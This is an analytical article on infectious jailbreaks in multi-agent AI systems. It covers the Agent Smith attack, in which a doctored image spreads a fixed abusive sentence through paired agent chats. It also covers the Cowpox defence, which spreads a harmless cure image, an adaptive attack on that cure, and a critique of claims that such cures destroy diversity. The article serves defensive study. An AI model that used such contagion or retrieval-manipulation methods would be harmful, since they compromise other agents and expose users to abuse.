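# Blocking contagion while preserving behavioural diversity in multi-agent AI systems

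## How harmful content spreads between agents, and why diversity matters

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, files or memories while they work. The exchange that lets the agents cooperate also lets harmful content spread, because whatever an attacker plants in one agent can reach the others through ordinary conversation. Researchers have built defences that stop this kind of contagion, but one type can also make the agents behave alike.

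In one example, 128 agents chat in pairs, each with an album of ten pictures to talk about. An attacker slips a doctored picture into four of the albums, and after about fifteen rounds of chat nearly every agent is repeating the same abusive sentence. The defenders then introduce a harmless picture, tuned so that agents pick it over the doctored one and pass it on to their partners. The abuse dies away, but the agents keep picking the harmless picture, so pair after pair talks politely about the cushion it shows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the first defence of this kind in *Cowpox* and concede that it may produce "monotonous conversation topics among the agents". In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) treat that loss of variety as a failure in its own right and measure it.

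### The paired-chat simulation

Both papers use a simulated world that *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced to study an attack. Each agent in this world has four parts. The first is a model that handles both images and text and generates the agent's messages; in most runs it is LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. The second is a text history of the agent's last three exchanges, and the third is an album of its last ten images. When either is full, each new item replaces the oldest. The fourth is a retrieval module, which picks an image from the album when the agent needs one.

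Each agent also has a persona, a short description of a character for the model to play. Gu and colleagues took the personas and pictures from data on the video game *Animal Crossing*, so the agents play characters such as snooty mice and lazy deer, and their albums contain pictures of objects such as toasters, bathtubs and garden benches.

At the start of each round, the simulation randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them. The questioner writes a plan, which is a sentence or two about the picture it wants to discuss. The retrieval module converts the plan and every image in the questioner's album into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the image whose vector best matches the plan's. The questioner asks about that image and the answerer replies. Both agents store the exchange in their histories, but only the answerer stores the image. In one chat that Gu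 and colleagues reproduce, a mouse called Gomes Gomes picks a zen cushion because it values relaxation, asks a deer about the material, and learns that it is probably cotton or polyester. The deer has now stored the cushion image and may discuss it with another agent later.

### The Agent Smith attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its training should prevent. An infectious jailbreak also makes the compromised agent pass the input on. In this simulation the input is a virus sample, an image with small alterations either across the whole picture or in a thin strip around its border. The retrieval module would return a perfect virus sample whatever the plan, which would let it spread. A questioner who saw it would ask a harmful question, and an answerer who saw it would give a harmful answer. The attacker needs to do nothing more after planting the image, because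 every chat in which an agent carrying it asks the question puts a copy into another agent's album.

Gu and colleagues reported that the virus sample took over nearly all of about one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. The paper attributes this to one image in one agent, but only the smaller runs started that way. To save computing time, the researchers started the million-agent run with copies in 1,024 albums, and 32 rounds still took eight graphics processors nearly a month. The runs that started from a single agent had 256 agents, and in the default configuration roughly 86 to 94 per cent of them had misbehaved at least once by the sixteenth round. Growth is exponential at first, so by the paper's own formula, starting the million-agent run from one agent would add only about 14 rounds in the ideal case.

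The conditions favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the model and the retrieval module, as well as sample conversations from a similar system to tune the image on. In most runs all the agents shared one model, so an image that worked on one would tend to work on the rest. Two years later, Ma and colleagues still ran their main tests on LLaVA-1.5. The numbers are good evidence of how contagion behaves once a virus sample works, but much weaker evidence of how easily anyone could make one for 2026 models.

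### The infection equation

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. In the notation of Wu and colleagues it reads:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

Here r is the share of agents that carry the virus sample, and t counts chat rounds. β (beta) is the probability that a carrier passes the sample to a clean partner when the carrier is the questioner. γ (gamma) is the probability that a carrier loses the sample in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album.

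The first term represents new infections. A new infection requires a questioner that carries the sample (probability r) and an answerer that does not (probability 1 − r). The sample then passes to the answerer with probability β. The term is divided by two because there is one chat for every two agents. The second term represents recoveries.

Suppose β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. When 10 per cent of agents carry the sample, the first term adds 3.6 percentage points per round and the second removes 1, so the infection grows. At 90 per cent, the first term again adds 3.6 points, because few clean agents remain, but the second removes 9, so the infection shrinks. The two terms balance at 75 per cent, where each equals 7.5 points. In general, they balance at 1 − 2γ/β, whatever the share of carriers at the start. Not every carrier misbehaves in every round, so Gu and colleagues include a probability, α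 (alpha), that a carrier does. With α = 0.95, the share that visibly misbehaves settles at 71.25 per cent.

The infection dies out if agents recover fast enough. Early in an outbreak almost every partner is clean, and a carrier asks the question in half its chats, so it infects β/2 agents per round. It remains a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects β/(2γ) others in total, which is four in the example. If this number is below one, carriers recover faster than they infect new agents, and the outbreak ends. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 would be enough to bring it below one. At exactly one the infection also fades, but more slowly. Gu and colleagues therefore proposed β ≤ 2γ as a test for defences, because any defence that meets this condition will eventually drive the infection to zero. They left the design of such a defence as an open problem.

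The equation holds β and γ constant, but both vary in the simulation. Recovery depends on the length of the album. An agent answers in about half the rounds, so ten new pictures take about twenty rounds to arrive and push out an old one. Agents with shorter albums recover faster. In one attack setting, 56 per cent of agents were misbehaving at round 16 when the album held two images, against 89 per cent when it held ten. Recovery should also slow as the outbreak grows, since a carrier whose partners are mostly carriers keeps receiving fresh copies. The equation is therefore more useful for estimating the threshold than for forecasting the final share. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) again treats contagion between agents as an epidemic.

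The equation does not account for what the agents talk about after the outbreak, so a defence that reduces r to zero passes the test perfectly even if all 128 agents end up discussing the same cushion.

### Two ways to put a number on sameness

To see what the equation misses, one needs a measure of variety. Two standard tools cover most of the ground.

Shannon entropy, from information theory, describes how evenly a set of choices spreads over the options. Ma and colleagues apply it to the images that agents retrieve:

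E = −Σ p log p

For each distinct image, p is the share of retrievals that returned it, and the sum runs over all the images. With eight chats and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 3 if the eight questioners retrieve eight different images, since every p is 1/8. If seven of them retrieve the cushion and one retrieves a toaster, the entropy is about 0.54. If all eight retrieve the cushion, it is zero. Changing the base multiplies every entropy by the same factor, so it does not affect one system's entropy as a percentage of another's.

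Entropy takes no account of how different the images are. Eight photographs of eight nearly identical toasters also score 3. For the content of the chats one needs a measure of meaning, and the usual one is cosine similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a model computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

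sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a remark about a cotton cushion has the vector (3, 4), a remark about a soft pillow has (4, 3), and a remark about a red toaster has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The cushion and the pillow score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the cushion and the toaster score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. If all the chats in a population score near 1 against each other, the agents are saying much the same thing, even if the wording varies.

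### The attack also makes agents alike

A defence can make a population of agents less varied, but an undefended outbreak does so more. Ma and colleagues ran the attack with no defence and tracked entropy retention. This is the retrieval entropy summed over the rounds so far, as a percentage of the same sum in a benign baseline (an identical system with no attack and no defence). In one typical setting, retention was 98 per cent after four rounds, 61 per cent after sixteen and 28 per cent after sixty-four. Across all the attack settings on LLaVA-1.5, it finished between 27 and 29 per cent. The figure is a running total that includes the healthy opening rounds, so entropy late in the run was lower than 28 per cent suggests.

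The chats themselves lost more diversity. Ma and colleagues also measured how widely the embeddings of each round's chats scatter around their average. By round 64, this scatter was 0.00 under attack, compared with 0.38 in the benign baseline.

The attack's design nearly guarantees a scatter of zero in a fully infected population. The virus sample is the best match for every plan, so carriers retrieve it whatever they would otherwise choose based on their personas. Gu and colleagues also set the harmful question and the harmful answer to the same fixed sentence, so every infected agent uses the same picture and says the same thing. An attack that let each agent do harm in its own words would leave more variety in the chats.

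In the tables of Ma and colleagues, the results for two of the eight attack settings, with altered borders of width 6 and width 12, are identical to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, so the safer count is seven settings. The depth of the collapse also varied between models. With InstructBLIP, another open model, entropy retention under attack fell to 52 per cent and then recovered to 64 per cent by round 64, when the chats were slightly more scattered than in the benign baseline. With InternVL2, retention fell to 14 per cent.

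Doing nothing, then, also reduces diversity, usually substantially. A defence should therefore be compared with the benign baseline to measure how much diversity the system has lost, and with the undefended attack to measure how much the defence has saved. A spreading cure can leave a system much less diverse than the benign baseline but still more diverse than it would have been with no defence.

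### What diversity is for

Variety matters for two main reasons, both tied to the jobs that people give to groups of agents.

One benefit of diversity is a supply of different ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies groups of agents that generate research proposals. One of its prompts gives an agent the role of an accomplished mid-career researcher who should challenge both junior and senior colleagues during four rounds of discussion. A fifth round produces the proposal. If every participant retrieves the same paper and makes the same point, the extra agents add cost without adding ideas.

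Diversity also matters because it can make agents' errors more independent. Suppose three agents each answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always fail on the same questions and in the same way, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent.

Agents often make the same errors even when they never communicate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models in pairs and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single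 model, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score. Agents that run on one shared model, as most of those in the paired-chat simulation do, probably start out even less independent than fifteen separate models, and feeding them all the same content will reduce their independence further.

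There is only weak evidence that varied agents resist infection better. Gu and colleagues compared terse prompts with prompts that pushed agents to play their roles and so produced longer, more varied chats. Under the weaker of their two border attacks, 81 per cent of agents were misbehaving at round 16 in the varied condition, compared with 91 per cent in the terse one. By round 24, both figures were 98 per cent or higher.

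A multi-agent system can perform its tasks well without being diverse, and it can be diverse while performing badly. Wu and colleagues asked the agents in their simulation ordinary questions about images and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The grades fell steeply under attack and recovered after the spreading cure took effect, yet the cure's designers warn of monotonous conversation. Each agent can answer well even while all of them keep returning to the same image. Conversely, agents that picked images at random and talked nonsense about them would score high on entropy but be useless.

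Diversity also does not guarantee safety. Gu and colleagues counted only exact matches, so they recorded some attacks as failures even though the agents had produced abuse in slightly different words. Those agents were a little more varied than the ones counted as infected, but no safer. By contrast, the cushion-bound population in the opening example was safe by the infection count but nearly uniform. The agents in the paired-chat simulation have no joint task that uniformity could harm, so we cannot use a drop in entropy there to estimate how much worse a research group or a voting panel would perform after the same treatment.

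## Cowpox, a cure that spreads from agent to agent

Cowpox produces cures like the harmless picture in the opening example. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to vaccines in a summary for lay readers. The disease cowpox is mild, and Edward Jenner used it in 1796 to protect people against smallpox.

The attacker has the same advantages as in *Agent Smith*, but the defender controls only a few agents. The others might run on millions of phones and vehicles, and the defender may lack the computing power to protect each one or the right to change its code. Cowpox therefore modifies only a few agents, and the cure spreads to the rest through ordinary chat.

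### From a suspicious answer to a cure

A defended agent chats like any other, but it also checks its own answers. It inserts each answer into a template chosen at random from a pool and asks a language model whether the content is malicious. If the model replies yes, the agent uses the answer, the image that prompted it and the chat history to compute a cure, which replaces the virus sample in its album.

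The defence can start only after a defended agent has received the virus sample and given a harmful answer, so the virus sample spreads unchecked until then.

Like the virus sample, the cure is a picture with small alterations. These raise its retrieval score for the plans an agent writes when its chat history contains harmful content. The virus sample scores very high on such plans, so the cure has to score slightly higher. An infected agent that receives the cure will retrieve it the next time it asks a question. The resulting conversation is harmless, and the agent that answers stores a copy of the cure.

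Wu and colleagues trace this process in one agent, a peppy mouse called Mary. Mary picked up the virus sample in round 3 and was passing it on by round 4. In round 25 a partner gave Mary the cure, and in round 26 Mary retrieved it and began to spread it instead. The virus sample was still in Mary's album at that point, since only defended agents replace it. In other agents, the cure outranks the virus sample until newer images push the sample out.

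There are two ways to build a cure. One starts from the virus sample:

c₁ = x_v + φ, where φ maximises R(x_v + φ, μ′) + L(M(x_v + φ, q), μ′)

Here x_v is the virus sample, φ (phi) is the alteration, and μ′ is the query that an agent produces from a malicious chat history. R is the retrieval score. M(x_v + φ, q) is the model's answer to a question q about the altered image, and L is a loss that grows as this answer moves away from the malicious content. The first term makes the image easy to retrieve, and the second makes it harmless. In most cases the second term was unnecessary, because raising the retrieval score alone erased the harmful effect after enough optimisation steps. The paper tentatively compares this to a neural network forgetting an old task while learning a new one.

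This method suits attacks that hide in a useful picture, because it can restore the picture's content. To check this, Wu and colleagues made 200 virus samples from ordinary images, turned them into cures and asked agents about all three versions. They compared the answers using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Compared with answers about the original images, answers about the cures scored between 0.82 and 0.87, while answers about the virus samples scored 0.01 or less.

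The other method starts from a benign image that the defended agent has saved from earlier chats:

c₂ = x_b + φ, where φ maximises R(x_b + φ, μ′) + R(x_b + φ, C)

x_b is the benign image and C is its caption. The second term keeps the image a good match for its own description, so that agents can still retrieve it for ordinary reasons. The optimisation stops once the cure outranks the virus sample. The paper gives two accounts of how the agent chooses x_b. Its main text takes the benign image with the highest retrieval score, while its listing of the algorithm samples one from the saved images. Sampling would probably produce more varied cures, since the top-scoring image may be the same one time after time.

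### The condition for success

To work out when the cure prevails, Wu and colleagues extend the infection equation to three groups. A share r of the agents is infected, a share c is cured, and the remaining 1 − r − c are clean agents with neither sample. β is still the probability that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer. ε (epsilon) is the probability that a cured questioner converts an infected answerer, and the simplified model uses the same value for clean answerers. η (eta) is the probability that an infected questioner converts a cured one. Then:

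dr/dt = ½[βr(1 − r − c) + ηrc − εrc]

dc/dt = ½[εc(1 − c) − ηrc]

The infection dies out if ε > η, that is, if the cure converts infected agents faster than the virus sample converts cured ones. By the second equation, the cured share c grows whenever ε(1 − c) is greater than ηr. Since r can never exceed 1 − c, ε > η keeps c growing until it reaches 1 and no infected agents remain. Equality is not enough, although the paper sometimes writes the condition as ε ≥ η. If ε = η, the last two terms of the first equation cancel and r can never fall.

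Wu and colleagues treat this condition as equivalent to the cure having a higher expected retrieval score than the virus sample, which is why much of the method is devoted to raising the cure's score.

The result concerns only where the system ends up, so a cure can satisfy the condition and still arrive too late to spare most of the population from infection. If β and ε are both 0.8 and η is 0.1, for example, the condition holds comfortably. Yet with 30 per cent of agents infected, 20 per cent cured and 50 per cent clean, the infected share still grows by 3.9 percentage points in the next round. It starts to shrink only when cured agents outnumber clean ones by more than 8 to 7.

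The proof also assumes that agents have unlimited histories and never lose a sample from their albums. In the simulation, they remember only three exchanges and ten images, so a cured agent can lose the cure and become vulnerable again. Under the proof's idealised assumptions, every agent ends up cured, which also raises the worry that agents will become too alike.

### Most agents fall ill before they recover

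The main experiment ran 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents, four of them defended, for 64 rounds with albums of ten images. The table shows the percentage of agents that had misbehaved at least once by round 32 (the cumulative infection rate) and the percentage that were misbehaving at the peak and at round 50 (the current rate).

| Attack | Defence | Cumulative, round 32 | Current, peak | Current, round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
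| Border, width 6 | None | 100 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| | Cure from virus sample | 90.6 | 74.2 | 3.1 |
| | Cure from benign image | 89.8 | 73.4 | 3.1 |
| Border, width 8 | None | 100 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| | Cure from virus sample | 91.4 | 75.8 | 1.6 |
| | Cure from benign image | 92.2 | 78.1 | 0 |
| Whole image, weaker | None | 93.8 | 99.2 | 96.9 |
| | Cure from virus sample | 83.6 | 55.5 | 3.1 |
| | Cure from benign image | 84.4 | 54.7 | 0.8 |
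| Whole image, stronger | None | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |
| | Cure from virus sample | 89.8 | 68.8 | 2.3 |
| | Cure from benign image | 90.6 | 71.1 | 3.1 |

Four defended agents were enough to end an outbreak that otherwise took over the whole system, but the recovery came late. Halfway through the run, between 51 and 64 per cent of agents were still misbehaving, and the rate didn't fall to 10 per cent until between rounds 35 and 40. In this experiment Cowpox worked more like a treatment than a vaccine, since most agents became infected before the cure reached them.

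In the paper's table, the undefended results for the width-6 border and the stronger whole-image attack are identical in every column except the peak, apparently because of a copying error. In both, 61 per cent of agents were misbehaving at round 16 although only 44 per cent had ever misbehaved, which is impossible under the paper's own definitions. These errors are far too small to explain the gap at round 50. The claim that Cowpox kept nearly 10 per cent of agents from ever catching the virus sample is less certain, because it rests on differences of 8 to 10 points between single figures with no error range. When Ma and colleagues ran Cowpox again in 2026, nearly every agent became infected at some point in most settings.

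Wu and colleagues conclude that building the cure from the virus sample usually works better. In their figures, this method was only one or two rounds faster, and each method did better on the peak rate in two of the four settings.

### What speeds the cure up

The cure enters circulation sooner when there are more defended agents, because together they receive the virus sample more often. A defended agent answers in half the rounds, so when 10 per cent of the population carries the sample, four defended agents together receive it about once in five rounds at best, while 16 would receive it almost once a round. As Wu and colleagues raised the number of defended agents to 16, the peak infection rate fell from 100 per cent to nearly 40.

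The number of defended agents therefore has to grow with the size of the system. With four defended agents in each case, the infection peaked later and higher in a population of 512 than in one of 128. By contrast, raising the number of agents infected at the start from 1 to 16 made the outbreak come earlier but hardly changed its peak.

Agents with small albums dropped the virus sample sooner, which lowered the peak, but they also dropped the cure sooner and could catch the virus sample again, so more of them were infected at some point. Longer chat histories helped cured agents spread the cure for longer, because the cure outranks other images when the history contains harmful content, and a longer history retains that content longer.

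The same dependence gives some reason to expect variety to return. Once an agent's last three exchanges contain nothing harmful, the condition the cure was tuned for is gone, and its advantage over the other images in the album shrinks. Whether conversation recovers would depend on how much advantage remains, especially for a cure made from a benign image, which the second term also tunes for ordinary retrieval.

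Cowpox also worked in a population that mixed two models and two retrieval encoders at random. The virus sample did worse there, while the cure did almost as well as before. A virus sample has to work on both the retrieval module and the model that writes the answer, whereas the cure mainly has to be retrieved.

### The inspector's mistakes

The defence depends on an inspector that recognises harmful answers. In the experiments, the inspector was the same small model that ran the agents, and it could reply only yes or no. Wu and colleagues tested it on harmful outputs from AdvBench, a standard test set, mixed with ordinary chats from the simulation. With a single check, it was right in 84.7 per cent of cases, raised a false alarm in 2.8 per cent and missed an attack in 12.5 per cent. With three checks, any one of which could raise the alarm, accuracy rose to 89.1 per cent and misses fell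 to 3.0 per cent, but false alarms rose to 7.9 per cent.

The paper calls these figures false positive and false negative rates, but each row sums to 100 per cent, so they appear to be shares of the whole test set. The usual rates would be higher. For example, if half the test items were harmful, a single check would have missed a quarter of the harmful ones.

Wu and colleagues argue that the misses matter little because a defended agent meets the virus sample many times and needs to catch it only once. That holds if the checks are independent. In this attack, however, every infected agent repeats the same sentence, so an inspector that misses it once may well miss it again. The random templates add some variation between checks, but Wu and colleagues do not test how much.

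Cowpox also treats false alarms as a minor concern, since so few agents can raise them. This seems reasonable for safety, but false alarms could reduce variety. Over 64 rounds, four defended agents give about 128 answers. Even at the stated rates, a healthy system would see about four false alarms with single checks and about ten with triple checks. Each would lead an agent to build a cure against a harmless remark and release an image tuned to be retrieved ahead of others whenever similar talk came up.

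### An attacker who knows about the cure

Wu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how Cowpox works and has a copy of the cure. The attacker made a new virus sample from the cure, designed to outrank it, and released the sample at round 65 of a 128-round run. A second outbreak followed but peaked much lower than the first, which suggests that some agents were already immune to the new sample.

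The paper's explanation is that the attacker has the harder task. A virus sample must score high in retrieval and also make the model produce a chosen harmful output, while the cure only needs the high score. From this the paper derives that for any virus sample there is a cure that scores at least as high. As a claim about scores, this is true but weak, because the virus sample itself satisfies it. A useful cure must also be harmless, though that is probably a much looser constraint than the attacker's. The evidence that harmless cures exist comes from the experiments, not the proof.

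The test used one new virus sample, released into a population that had just recovered. The sample targeted the ranking, not the inspector, so the test provides no evidence about harmful content that the inspector would accept as normal.

### Good answers about the same picture

The GPT-4o grades that recovered after the cure took effect were for answers to questions from LLaVA-Bench, a standard test set. Wu and colleagues also found that Cowpox barely changed the grades when there was no attack, so the defence did not make individual answers noticeably worse.

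The Cowpox paper reports no measure of diversity, and the grades do not provide one. GPT-4o graded each agent's answers on their own merits, so the average grade involves no comparison between agents. If every agent earns 80 points, the average is 80 whether the 64 questioners in a round pick 64 different pictures or all pick the cushion. The benchmark also supplies the topic, whereas a loss of variety would show in the topics that agents choose for themselves. The BLEU test has the same limit. It shows that a cure can preserve the content of one picture, such as a rocking chair, but all the agents could still spend the day discussing that picture.

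Wu and colleagues acknowledge that defended agents tend to select only one or two cures when retrieval operates normally, and they warn that this can make conversation monotonous. They think it probably happens because an agent's profile changes little from round to round, particularly while infection is high. The profile shapes the plan, and the plan determines which image the agent retrieves, so a stable profile keeps bringing back the same cure. They also note that the cure cannot fully restore lost information, and that they tested both attack and defence in a single simulated environment.

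As a remedy, they propose switching off retrieval for a time and making the defended agents release cures based on different images each time. They did not test this, but the entropy formula gives a rough idea of what it could achieve. With 64 questioners, retrieval entropy can be at most 6 bits, and 16 cures used equally would give 4 bits.

Getting agents to use the cures equally is the difficult part. The defended agents would start with varied cures, but the other agents would retrieve whichever image scored highest, so a cure with even a slight general advantage could crowd out the rest. Cures built from the virus sample would add little variety, since those made from the same sample would tend to show the same picture. Benign images are a better starting point. The optimisation stops just above the virus sample's score, which should leave the cures with similar scores, and the caption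 term could then make the choice between them depend on an agent's plan.

A cure can also spread without a shared image. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-propagating ideas among text-based agents, describes many cases in which a healthy agent passed on its immunity by persuading an infected one to rewrite the file that defines its character. Such persuasion needs no fixed wording, so it could in principle spread protection without giving every agent the same topic to talk about.

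## Why a spreading cure can make agents alike

Wu and colleagues treat monotonous conversation as a limitation of Cowpox that a design change might fix. Ma and colleagues go further, arguing mathematically that a cure which spreads from agent to agent "inevitably" reduces diversity and that the loss is "irreversible". They also argue that local purification, in which each agent finds and deletes the virus sample in its own album, avoids the loss altogether.

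The first argument is sound for a single cure that reaches every agent and keeps outranking every other picture. The Cowpox paper gives several reasons to doubt that actual cures behave this way.

### A mixture of three groups

Ma and colleagues divide the agents into benign, infected and cured groups. Each group has a retrieval distribution, which lists the images its members retrieve and the probability of each. The distribution for the whole system is a weighted mixture of the three:

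P = b·P_b + r·P_r + c·P_c

The weights b, r and c are the shares of benign, infected and cured agents, and they add up to 1. If a quarter of the agents are cured and always retrieve the cushion, and no other agent does, the cushion makes up a quarter of the system's retrievals.

The entropy of this mixture has an upper limit:

E(P) ≤ b·E(P_b) + r·E(P_r) + c·E(P_c) + E(b, r, c)

The first three terms add up to the average of the groups' entropies, weighted by group size. The last term is the entropy of the three groups' shares of the agents. It is zero when all the agents belong to one group and highest when the groups are equally large.

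Lee (2026), in *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions*, proves this bound for continuous quantities, and the same steps work for a list of images. In a chat picked at random, the uncertainty about the questioner's group is E(b, r, c). Once the group is known, the remaining uncertainty about which image the questioner retrieved is the weighted average. These add up to the right-hand side, which is the uncertainty about the group and image together. The image alone cannot be more uncertain than the two together, so E(P) cannot exceed this sum.

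Lee also shows that the gap between the entropy and its upper limit equals the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing the image. If no image occurs in more than one group, the image reveals the group, and the entropy equals the upper limit. The entropy of a mixture is also never less than the weighted average of its groups' entropies.

Ma and colleagues then assume that benign agents retrieve many different images, while cured agents "rigidly" retrieve the cure, so E(P_c) is close to zero. As the cured share approaches 1, the benign term, the infected term and the entropy of the shares all vanish. Only E(P_c) remains, so the entropy of the whole system falls towards zero.

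### One cure or ten

A small example shows the size of the effect. Before the attack, all the agents are benign and choose evenly among ten images, so the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

After the attack and the cure, 10 per cent of the agents are benign and choose as before, while 90 per cent are cured and always retrieve the same cure. The benign agents contribute 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23 nats, the cured agents contribute nothing, and the 10/90 split itself adds 0.33 nats. The total entropy is therefore at most 0.56 nats, about a quarter of the original. It equals this limit if the cure is not one of the original ten images.

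If the cured agents use ten different cures equally, their own entropy is 2.30 nats, and the upper limit for the system rises to 2.63. The lower limit, which is the weighted average, is 2.30. This shows that variety survives, because the system's entropy is at least as high as before the attack. If the ten cures all differ from the original ten images, the entropy reaches the upper limit, because twenty images are now in circulation.

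The table gives the entropy for these cases and two others, on the assumption that the cures differ from the original images.

| Cures in use | 90 per cent of agents cured | All agents cured |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.56 | 0 |
| Two, used equally | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Ten, with one taking 91 per cent of cure retrievals | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Ten, used equally | 2.63 | 2.30 |

The result therefore depends heavily on how many cures there are and how evenly agents use them. A second cure roughly doubles the entropy when 90 per cent of agents are cured, and Wu and colleagues reported "one or two" cures in use. But even ten cures add little entropy if one dominates.

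Ma and colleagues justify the near-zero entropy of cured agents by saying that it has to be very low "to ensure suppression". But suppression only requires each cure to outrank the virus sample, and ten different cures could all do that. If each agent always retrieved the same cure but different agents had different cures, each agent would be monotonous while the system would still be varied. The argument excludes this case because it rests on the assumption that all the agents share a single cure. That assumption is roughly true of Cowpox as its designers tested it, but not of every defence that spreads a cure.

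### Does every agent end up cured?

The argument also needs the cured share to tend to 1. Ma and colleagues model movement between the groups with one general formula. In each round, the share of agents that move from group x to group y is

½ · T(x→y) · (share of x) · (share of y)

where T(x→y) is the probability of conversion. They then name two conditions for recovery. The cure must convert infected agents faster than the virus sample infects benign ones, and also faster than the virus sample converts cured ones. From these conditions they conclude that the cure takes over the whole system.

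Neither condition concerns movement between the benign and cured groups, which is the only movement left once the virus sample has gone. At that point the formula gives the change in the cured share per round as

½ · [T(b→c) − T(c→b)] · b · c

The cured share grows if and only if benign agents become cured more readily than cured agents become benign. The conclusion therefore requires this third condition, which the paper leaves out. The first of the paper's two stated conditions is unnecessary in the Cowpox model, where the infection dies out whenever ε > η, however quickly the virus sample infects benign agents.

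In their theorem, Wu and colleagues claim only that the infected share tends to zero. The cured share tends to 1 in their proof because they make the idealised assumption that agents never lose the cure.

One can estimate what happens when agents do lose the cure by applying the infection equation of Gu and colleagues to the cure itself. Suppose the virus sample has gone. A cured questioner passes the cure to a benign answerer with probability ε, and a cured agent loses the cure with probability γ in each round. Then:

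dc/dt = εc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The cured share settles at 1 − 2γ/ε, or falls to zero if ε ≤ 2γ. With ε = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it settles at 75 per cent. In the ten-image example with a single cure, that share gives an entropy of 1.14 nats, about half the original value. With ε = 0.2, the cure slowly disappears and only benign agents are left.

These probabilities are illustrative, and the equation probably overstates how easily the cure is lost, because it ignores the new copies that carriers keep receiving. Even so, the calculation shows that a cure can succeed without occupying the whole system permanently. The condition that Gu and colleagues derived for eliminating a virus sample also determines whether the cure eventually disappears.

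### How long the cure keeps its advantage

The value of ε after recovery depends on how often agents still prefer the cure to other pictures. The virus sample suits any plan, but the cure gets its advantage from harmful content in the chat history. This difference in design suggests that cured agents should be more varied than infected ones, although Ma and colleagues assume that they are not.

Three harmless chats clear an agent's history, but the cure can stay in its album for about twenty rounds. For most of that time, the agent's history may give the cure no special advantage.

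Carrying the cure does not in itself reduce diversity. If every agent's album held the cure and the same nine other pictures, and the agents chose evenly among the ten, the entropy would be 2.30 nats, as before the attack. If they chose the cure half the time and each of the other nine equally often, it would be 1.79 nats, or 78 per cent of the original. Ma and colleagues' model can describe such agents only by giving the cured group a high entropy, which contradicts the assumption behind the predicted collapse.

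There is little direct evidence about how large the cure's advantage is. Wu and colleagues report scores for Mary, one of the agents in the Cowpox experiments. The virus sample scored only slightly higher than the benign picture Mary should have retrieved, and the cure that she later retrieved instead scored only slightly higher than the virus sample. A change of topic could easily reverse margins this small, but they come from a single agent.

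The cure's advantage may also last. An agent writes its plan from its chat history, so several chats about a cushion may lead to another plan about a cushion, which retrieves the cushion again. This loop can occur without harmful content, and it would add to the effect that Wu and colleagues suspect stable agent profiles have.

### "Inevitable" and "irreversible"

Ma and colleagues assume one shared cure that every agent always retrieves, so the entropy has to be zero and the loss of diversity is inevitable. But these assumptions do not follow from the aim of stopping the infection, so the paper has not shown that every spreading cure must cause this loss.

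The paper's case for "irreversible" is weaker because it depends on the form of the equation. In that equation, a cured agent can return to the benign group only by meeting a benign agent, so if the cured share reached 1, no benign agents would be left to meet and nobody could return. In the simulation, however, an album drops its oldest picture when a new one arrives, whichever group the partner belongs to.

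A better argument for permanent loss is based on the supply of pictures. No new pictures enter the simulation after it starts. Each chat copies a picture into the answerer's album, which may push out an older one, and once the last copy of a picture is gone, no agent can retrieve it. Suppose an agent receives only the cure for about twenty rounds. If its album stores duplicates, as the simple queue in the papers implies, it will then hold ten copies of the cure and nothing else. The agent would have to retrieve the cure even if the cure no longer had any advantage.

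Variety is therefore more likely to return if the cure's advantage fades before copies of it fill the albums. A long outbreak before the cure arrives reduces variety further, because copies of the virus sample also push out benign pictures. Agents that regularly took in new images from outside the group could recover even from a complete loss, so a loss that is permanent in the simulation may not be permanent in other systems.

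The measurements show both patterns. In two of Ma and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 attack settings, Cowpox's entropy retention rose between rounds 32 and 64, so entropy was not falling steadily relative to the benign baseline over that period. In the other settings, retention continued to fall.

### Does local purification restore benign entropy?

Ma and colleagues make the opposite claim for their own defence. Local purification sends no cure to other agents, so the cured group is always empty and the mixture has only two parts:

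P = b·P_b + r·P_r

If the infected share tends to zero, only the benign distribution is left, and the system's entropy tends to that of a benign system. This conclusion assumes that purification eliminates the infection and that purified agents then retrieve images as if no attack had happened.

The paper's model of recovery does not fit the defence, because purification happens inside an agent and does not require contact with another. The first equation, for a system with no cure, lets infected agents recover on their own, as in Gu and colleagues' model. But the general formula that replaces it makes every change of group depend on contact, so an infected agent can recover only by meeting a benign one.

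Suppose 90 per cent of agents are infected and the probability of recovery is 0.9. Under the contact formula, the infected share falls by about 4 percentage points per round, before counting new infections. If each agent instead purifies itself with the same probability, it falls by 81 points. If every agent is infected, none recover under the contact formula, while internal purification would still clear 90 per cent of them.

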